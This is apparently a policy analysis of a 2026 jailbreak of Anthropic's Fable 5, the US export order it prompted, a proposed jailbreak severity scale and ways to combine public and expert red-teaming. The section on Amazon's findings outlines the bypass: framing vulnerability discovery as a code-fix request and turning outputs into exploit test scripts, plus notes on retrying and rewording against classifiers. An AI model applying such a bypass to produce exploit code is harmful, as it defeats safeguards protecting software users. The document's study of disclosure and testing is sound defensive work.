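Amazon's researchers had found their own way past the safeguards, and Amazon reported it privately to the government. AI Central reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials on the evening of 11 June. The government may have asked for Amazon's opinion first, according to a Politico source cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Coordinated disclosure would normally require Amazon to tell Anthropic before it told officials,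 but the published accounts don't establish whether it did.

### Which report prompted the order?

Most of the evidence suggests that the Amazon report prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of the report. On the day of the order, an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials named Amazon and mentioned five other companies that had found a workaround.

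0DIN offers a rival account that gives public jailbreaking more credit. The company, which says it had already catalogued eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, wrote that one researcher's published bypass had helped take the model away from every customer. CyberScoop named both Amazon and another researcher as causes of the government's alarm, and Pliny's post may well have added to it. But 0DIN runs a bounty for jailbreaks, and its business benefits from the idea that a single published jailbreak can make a government act. The officials who spoke to reporters talked about companies.

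The Commerce Department's explanation mentions neither. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's testing centre was then called.

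Kessler's answer doesn't rule out that Amazon's report prompted that evaluation. But outsiders can't check what the evaluation found. A few days before Fable's release, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

Officials may also have had a reason unrelated to how good the jailbreak was. According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had used the same method. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

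### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

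The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), which wrote to Lutnick about the order, described it as an "is informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. Kessler told Congress that other departments did not need to review the letter, and none did.

The government and Anthropic describe the hours before the order very differently. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and of not taking seriously a request to fix the problem, according to Fox Business. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details in the first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both sides have reputations to protect, and neither has published a record of the calls. Anthropic said publicly that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of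 a narrow jailbreak.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Reddie (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick says his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but he doesn't say that the original alarm was mistaken.

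### What had Amazon's researchers found?

The best outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it.

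By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with a plain request to fix it. In several more steps done by hand, the researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

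Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy, but judged that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris writes that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the experts' appeal is evidence of how much defenders valued the model, but not of how dangerous the flaw was.

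Anthropic's later description sounds a little worse than Moussouris's. Anthropic says Fable 5 identified several flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, because a script that checks a repair often has to try the attack. Anthropic calls the work routine and defensive, but its own list of cybersecurity uses puts developing exploits among the "high-risk" activities that Fable's classifiers should block.

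Anthropic's main argument is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

That is good evidence about the examples in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the researchers tried it only on programs with easy flaws, weaker models would have matched Fable 5 even if the technique could also have got Fable 5 to reveal flaws that take Mythos 5's abilities to find. A better test would apply the technique to code with very hard flaws and compare Fable 5 with both Mythos 5 and weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

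Fox Business reports that the administration's side claims the opposite, that the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. No published evidence supports this claim. CyberScoop wrote that the abilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, but the detailed accounts come from Anthropic and from an expert to whom Anthropic gave the report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. Amazon's interests are less clear. AI Central notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest backer and main cloud provider but also sells competing models, so it stood to lose as well as gain from the shutdown.

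Neither kind of testing had shown what someone could do with a jailbroken Fable 5 that they couldn't do with other tools, which was what mattered most to officials. The planned tests had measured how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak. Pliny's post showed some of the model's answers but didn't compare them with what other tools could produce. Even Amazon's report, from skilled researchers with a definite target, was ambiguous enough that one side saw a national security threat and the other saw ordinary debugging.

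### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says the model may reveal some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, and the difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, that would fall to about 10%. Monitoring might stop the attacker long before the hundredth attempt. Rewording the prompt might also improve the attacker's chances, as Shen and colleagues found when they lightly reworded jailbreaks that OpenAI had weakened.

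Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong", but no one else has reported CAISI's opinion. That opinion of the old safeguards seems inconsistent with an order that another part of the same department issued because someone had got past them. CAISI may have judged the safeguards as a whole while others worried about one gap.

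The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that Anthropic couldn't remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing flaws. In July she published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

The benefit of the new classifier is less certain. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help as before, unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop it. If Anthropic is right about the report, the classifier adds very little protection. It would matter a great deal if the technique could have reached harder flaws, a possibility that Anthropic's published tests leave open.

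Fable 5's strict safeguards may have made such a report more likely. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin blocks more harmless requests, and an outsider who gets the model to answer one of them can report it as a jailbreak.

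### Was it reasonable to act first?

The government had an argument for acting before it had proof. Officials believed that a public model might give foreign attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and nobody can take back an attack plan after the model has provided it. Even a small chance that the report is right can justify a suspension when the possible harm is much larger than the harm a suspension would cause.

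Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day offline does one unit of harm and a day with a dangerous jailbreak in circulation does 20. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. An official who has just heard from a large cloud company that its researchers jailbroke the model could easily estimate a higher chance than that.

But by the same reasoning, officials should keep updating their estimate. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws. Anyone with the report and access to GPT-5.5 could have checked this, probably within days. If the check had lowered their estimate to 2%, another day offline would have done one unit of harm and prevented an expected harm of only 0.4. The case for a suspension of a day or two is therefore much stronger than the case for 18 days, unless officials had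 evidence they haven't disclosed.

CNAS lists milder steps that could have come before cutting off the public: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, and limiting access to users with a verified identity. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could probably have made its cybersecurity classifiers much stricter for a while and left everything else running. This would have annoyed many programmers, but other users would have kept the model.

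Anthropic objected that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if it applied to every developer. AISI broke every system it tested over two years, which supports this objection. The government could reasonably reply that more capable models should meet a stricter standard, but officials would then need to say how capable a model and how serious a jailbreak must be for that standard to apply, and the order specified neither. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

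CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for assessing reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try variations, test it on other developers' models and rate its severity before the government decided what to do. In the Fable 5 case, this would have produced a second comparison with other developers' models, in addition to Anthropic's, which was the only one published.

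Anthropic has agreed to some of this voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has promised to let federal authorities test frontier models for weaknesses before release, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

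### A scale for severity

After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Four scores determine a jailbreak's level.

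| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on one flaw only | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
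| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or almost anyone could find it |

If capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Raters can't lower this level, but they can raise it if they think the total understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

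Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given an attacker something valuable and scored well above zero for capability gain. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

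A rating is therefore valid only for a particular date and the other tools available then. This is sensible if the aim is to measure danger, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall as competitors release better models, even if the developer does nothing. The safeguard would be no stronger, and attackers would have more ways to do the same harm.

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. A technique gets zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks once somebody posts it. The higher rating matches the danger, since more attackers can use a public technique, but it means that severity depends partly on what the finder did with the jailbreak as well as on how bad the flaw was. If Anthropic paid by severity, it would have to make sure that posting a jailbreak didn't increase the reward.

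A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 no matter how many people see it, so Pliny's post would be CJS-0 if its answers on cybersecurity were no better than those of weaker models. The scale doesn't cover the chemistry, explosives or psychological manipulation that Pliny also claimed.

### Would the scale have settled the dispute?

Anthropic's account of the Amazon report implies zero capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. The administration claimed that the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would put it near the top of the scale. The scale helps identify where the two accounts differ, but not which one is correct.

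It also means that a small disagreement can change the rating a lot. Suppose two raters look at the Amazon report, and one gives it zero for capability gain while the other gives it the lowest score above zero. The first rater stops at CJS-0. The second has to add the other scores, and asking the model to fix code would presumably get the top score for discoverability, since programmers routinely make such requests. The second rater could end up well above zero, with no power to lower the level.

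CNAS proposed a similar set of four axes a few days earlier. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task. Anthropic doesn't score this separately, though it matters a lot for a model that can carry out several stages of a cyberattack. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would presumably have scored higher on depth once AISI extended it to agentic tasks.

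The most detailed criticism comes from *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a post on the security blog Resilient Cyber that responded to Anthropic's first outline of the scale. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies used its scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

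Resilient Cyber expects the jailbreak scale to have the same problem. A jailbreak could be trivial in a customer service chatbot and disastrous in an agent with access to a company's live systems, but the four axes don't include what the model is connected to. A single developer could hardly know how every customer has set up its model. Although the scores omit these connections, Anthropic does consider real use in its response, and says it will act fastest on jailbreaks that attackers are using to damage power grids or banks.

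The blog also objects to developers controlling a scale that rates their own products. It favors an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, which has been developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The blog's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, but the objection is still a good one. The Amazon dispute depended on capability gain, and Anthropic ran the tests that put it at zero. A shortage of scales isn't the problem, since 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had already described another, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. Giving a second laboratory access to the jailbreak, the guarded model and several weaker models would do more to settle a rating than creating another scale.

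### A place to send the next report

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a HackerOne programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. A narrow finding like Amazon's would have been a poor fit for Anthropic's older bounty, which is for universal jailbreaks, but the new programme accepts narrow ones too. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It did not mention a reward for submissions in its announcements, and it doesn't appear to have published any results from the programme.

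The programme may shorten the time between finding a jailbreak and fixing it. But Anthropic reviews the submissions itself, so people who think it will underrate their report have less reason to use the programme. Amazon, which had invested billions in Anthropic, had a way to reach the company but still took its finding to the government.

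## How can public and structured testing be combined?

Experts and bounty participants tested Fable 5 before its launch, but Anthropic opened a channel for reporting narrow cybersecurity jailbreaks only after a government order had led it to take the model offline. A developer that plans public and structured testing together can let each group of testers build on what the previous group found. It can also decide in advance how to handle jailbreaks found after release.

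### Four stages

Developers have used each step in the sequence below, but nobody seems to have published results from running all the steps on one model.

| Stage | Question it answers | What it passes on | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and government tests before release | What can the model do without safeguards, and how long does a skilled team need to get past them? | Unguarded answers for graders to compare with, a list of repaired flaws, and the experts' hours | The experts have retested every repair, and a fresh attack takes them longer than a limit set beforehand |
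| Vetted bounty | Do outsiders with other ideas find what the experts missed? | New techniques, a grader that people have tried to fool, and a record of effort | Participants have put in the planned hours, and the developer has fixed every universal jailbreak they found |
| Limited public test of a guarded version | What happens when anyone can try, and can staff cope with the reports? | Full logs, including failures, and the names of the best entrants | No serious find remains open, and staff are answering reports on time |
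| Standing channel after release | Do the safeguards still hold as attackers learn? | Reproduced jailbreaks for testing later models | None; a serious find sends the safeguards back to the experts |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI advise developers to complete an internal review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before they launch a programme for outside testers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That way, developers don't pay outsiders to find weaknesses they already know about.

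Experts also need access that would be dangerous to give a crowd. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how AISI tested the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. AISI had versions of the models that don't refuse requests and could read a safety monitor's reasoning. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which OpenAI used to improve its product, classifiers and enforcement. CAISI, the US testing centre, found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session or impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

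In the bounty, the developer could check the participants' skill by secretly giving some of them a version with weak safeguards. In the public test, a jailbreak of a very capable new model could do harm. To reduce this risk, the developer could put the new classifiers on an older model or set harmless targets, but it would then have to check whether successful techniques also work on the new model and on dangerous questions.

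A developer should set the conditions before it sees any results, since afterwards it can nearly always find a reason to go ahead. Four weeks of expert testing, a two-month bounty like Anthropic's first and a one-week demo would take more than three months in sequence. A developer that releases models more often than that could overlap the stages, or run the full sequence only when a model is much more capable than the last or has new safeguards.

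### What a contest can tell the experts

Bozdemir and colleagues want developers to use bounties, contests and red teams, each for a different purpose. They expect bounties to find jailbreaks in deployed systems, contests to show how skill is distributed and how tactics spread, and red teams to stress-test many models and configurations.

The organisers' own contest supports their claim about skill. All 124 players who solved at least ten of the 11 challenges tried the final one, and 73 solved it. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten, 46 tried it and one solved it. The contrast is slightly exaggerated because the final counts towards the total, but the organisers could clearly have used the easier challenges to pick people for a harder private test. A public contest on one model can therefore also supply testers for the vetted bounty on the next.

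To show that the three methods together find more flaws than a single method would on the same budget, someone would have to record which method found each flaw first and how much it cost to find.

### What happens to a public find

A report from the public is useful only if somebody acts on it, and often nobody does. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply. They also tried the feedback tools in Google's products and found no way to describe a jailbreak technique rather than a single bad answer.

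Once a report arrives, staff have to reproduce it, which is hard because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, staff who try it ten times will miss it 60% of the time and may dismiss a real flaw. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They also need to know which version of the model and its classifiers the finder used. The NCSC and AISI recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

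Next, someone rates the jailbreak. Kumari reports in *AI jailbreak* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a shared method for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. A shared method makes ratings easier to compare, but developers could still use it to underrate flaws in their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want people who find jailbreaks to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

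The developer then makes a fix and tests it on the original jailbreak, reworded versions, and harmless requests that look similar. Without the harmless requests, a classifier that blocks everything would pass. An outside body has taken part in this step at least once, when CAISI tested the classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report on Fable 5.

Finally, the developer adds the jailbreak to a catalogue and reruns it on every later model. The developer should also rerun the catalogue whenever it changes a classifier, because a change that reduces false alarms could let an old jailbreak work again.

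A developer can do all of this alone, but a jailbreak may also affect its rivals' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would pay finders from a fund that the developers supply, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated fixes for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

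FLARE-AI is at an early stage and works only if developers respond. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he stands to gain from a larger role for outsiders, but a clearinghouse would still solve a problem that no single developer can. Anthropic has separately promised to take part in a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up by a June 2026 executive order.

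### What 0DIN's counts show

The company 0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model as soon as it comes out. 0DIN reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

As 0DIN says, this is probably evidence that Anthropic's models are getting harder to break. But 0DIN doesn't say how many jailbreaks it tried. The 130 that worked on Opus 4.7 would be about 87% of a catalogue of 150, but under 3% of a catalogue of 5,000. The catalogue may also have grown between tests, in which case the share that worked fell even faster than the count.

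The Fable 5 figure is the least certain. 0DIN says it completed its run before Anthropic suspended the model, but also that the suspension cut its testing short, so it isn't clear whether every jailbreak was adequately tested. If only half were, the full count might have been about 22, which would still be a large drop. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and 0DIN doesn't say how it counted harmful answers from the older model. 0DIN doesn't appear to have published a new count since Fable 5 returned.

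Even a complete count would favour newer models, because people usually add a jailbreak to a catalogue after it has worked on an existing model. A developer can also train a model on known jailbreaks, or on reports of similar ones. The model then does well on the catalogue but may not resist new jailbreaks.

Testers can check whether a fix works beyond the examples the developer has seen by keeping part of the catalogue secret. In a hypothetical test, 40 of 100 shared jailbreaks and 40 of 100 secret ones work on the old model. If 2 of the shared ones and 30 of the secret ones work on the new model, the developer has mostly fixed the specific examples. If only 5 of the secret ones work, the improvement extends to jailbreaks the developer hasn't seen. Because the developer can't directly fix a secret jailbreak, testers should withhold only minor ones, or share everything and write new variations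 after the fix.

0DIN sells AI security testing and advertises its scanner in the same article as the counts, so it benefits if readers conclude that every model has vulnerabilities and needs continued testing. It had less reason to invent a sharp improvement by Anthropic, which makes the downward trend more believable than 0DIN's prediction that the count is "bound to climb".

### Giving the public permission

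A good channel for reporting jailbreaks doesn't help people who are afraid to use it. The forum post *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* argues that jailbreaking is already a kind of red-teaming for released models, but that its uncertain status creates bad incentives and makes the results hard to survey. The post suggests that companies let people attack models in ways their terms normally forbid, perhaps after a simple registration. Companies would also state publicly which outputs they are trying to prevent, so that a successful attack would show that they had fallen short of a specific commitment. A third party would run the platform and publish the results without the harmful content.

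The post suggests using a "surrogate" target, a harmless output that a company publicly commits to preventing. For example, the company might promise that its model will never write stories about Victorian England. Anyone could then try to make the model write one and publish the result without spreading anything dangerous or offensive, and academics could list the work on their CVs.

One commenter objected that this would make companies work on pretend problems instead of real threats. The author replied that a company that can stop its model from producing one thing is better able to stop it from producing another. That depends on how the company does it. As the post points out, a company could cheat by adding a special filter for the surrogate, which would reveal nothing about its other safeguards.

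The vetted bounty could test whether a surrogate is useful. If 50 techniques break the promise about Victorian England and 40 of them also get answers to dangerous questions, the public can learn a lot from attacking the harmless target. If only two of them do, the company should choose another surrogate.

The proposal would also let people keep their techniques secret, on the grounds that a company that learns each one can patch it and claim to be safe without having solved the underlying problem. Secrecy makes sense for measuring how weak a model is, but staff can't reproduce or fix a jailbreak they haven't seen. The independent platform could keep the technique secret for a set period, use it to test the company's claims, and then give it to the company. That delay would be hard to justify for a jailbreak that helps people make weapons.

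The post doesn't explain how to get companies to agree to its proposal, and its author admits they are not an expert. But parts of the proposal now exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement. People who find jailbreaks can publish them once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers.

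### Publicity and unpaid work

Anthropic doesn't pay for reports to that channel, which illustrates the common suspicion that developers use public testing for publicity, or to get outsiders to do work they should be paying for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more public reporting, but they supply some of the best evidence for this suspicion. They write that developers like to boast when a model withstands outside testing, so developers have a reason to play down successful attacks, and they also grade those attacks themselves. Moussouris asked Barton-Cooper and Gleave why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not get paid.

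Not every public jailbreaking test is just publicity. Anthropic announced that someone had found a universal jailbreak in its 2025 demo, published its estimate of the hours involved and paid the winners. A developer that only wanted good press could have run a shorter test or disclosed less. A company can make its motives easier to judge by promising, before a test begins, to publish the result whatever it is.

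The complaint about costs is stronger. The $300,000 in prizes for the relaunched Arena paid for two weeks of attempts by everyone who entered. The same money would pay one tester at $100 an hour for about a year and a half. But the developer also needs staff to sort and reproduce the reports, which the NCSC and AISI warn can be expensive. They add that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

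The most important factor is whether the developer cuts its own testing when it invites the public to test. Outsiders can't easily check this because developers rarely publish what they spend on testing. Paying for useful reports to the standing channel, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend, would at least weaken the complaint.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed official text on outside testing, and it doesn't accept public testing in place of expert testing. It sets out what developers of the most capable models should do to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, developers may show compliance in other ways, and enforcement of the underlying rules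 was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Developers who sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and secure ways to handle information. They should get enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. It can also proceed without one if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty.

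The code gives a public call for applicants as an example of such a search. A skilled hobbyist could therefore become an official evaluator, but only by qualifying as an individual, not just by entering a contest.

Public testing appears mainly in the code's rules for the period after release. Developers must monitor their models, and the code's examples of monitoring methods include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, community-run evaluations and watching social media. Developers must consider these examples but don't have to adopt any particular one. HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, pressed for bounties and red-teaming while the code was being drafted. Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, were pleased that the final text reflected many of HackerOne's recommendations.

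The code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access after release. Developers may not retaliate, legally or by technical means such as blocking access, against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. A developer can delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would make the risk much worse. These terms are far more generous than those of the private bounties, but they cover only evaluators whom the developer selects under published criteria, not uninvited jailbreakers.

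The code's introduction says that regulators should recognise other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A developer could try to argue that a large public contest qualifies, but it would need evidence that a crowd does at least as well as qualified experts. No published test has compared the two fairly.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a voluntary government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order creates no new mandatory rules and is a weaker version of a draft that President Trump declined to sign in May. The order also disclaims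 any power to require a licence or advance approval for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. It therefore creates no compulsory expert test that a public contest could replace.

NIST's 2024 profile comes closer to treating public and structured testing as equals, because it counts an organised public exercise as a form of red-teaming. But the profile is also voluntary, and listing the public alongside experts doesn't mean that either group can replace the other.

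Britain also relies on cooperation. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says it aims both to inform governments about risks and to help developers improve their security. According to HackerOne's *Aligning Global Standards*, the government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity in January 2025, after a consultation in which HackerOne asked for red-teaming and a way to report vulnerabilities. In their principles, the NCSC and AISI go furthest in encouraging public reports about safeguards, but even they tell developers to do their own testing first.
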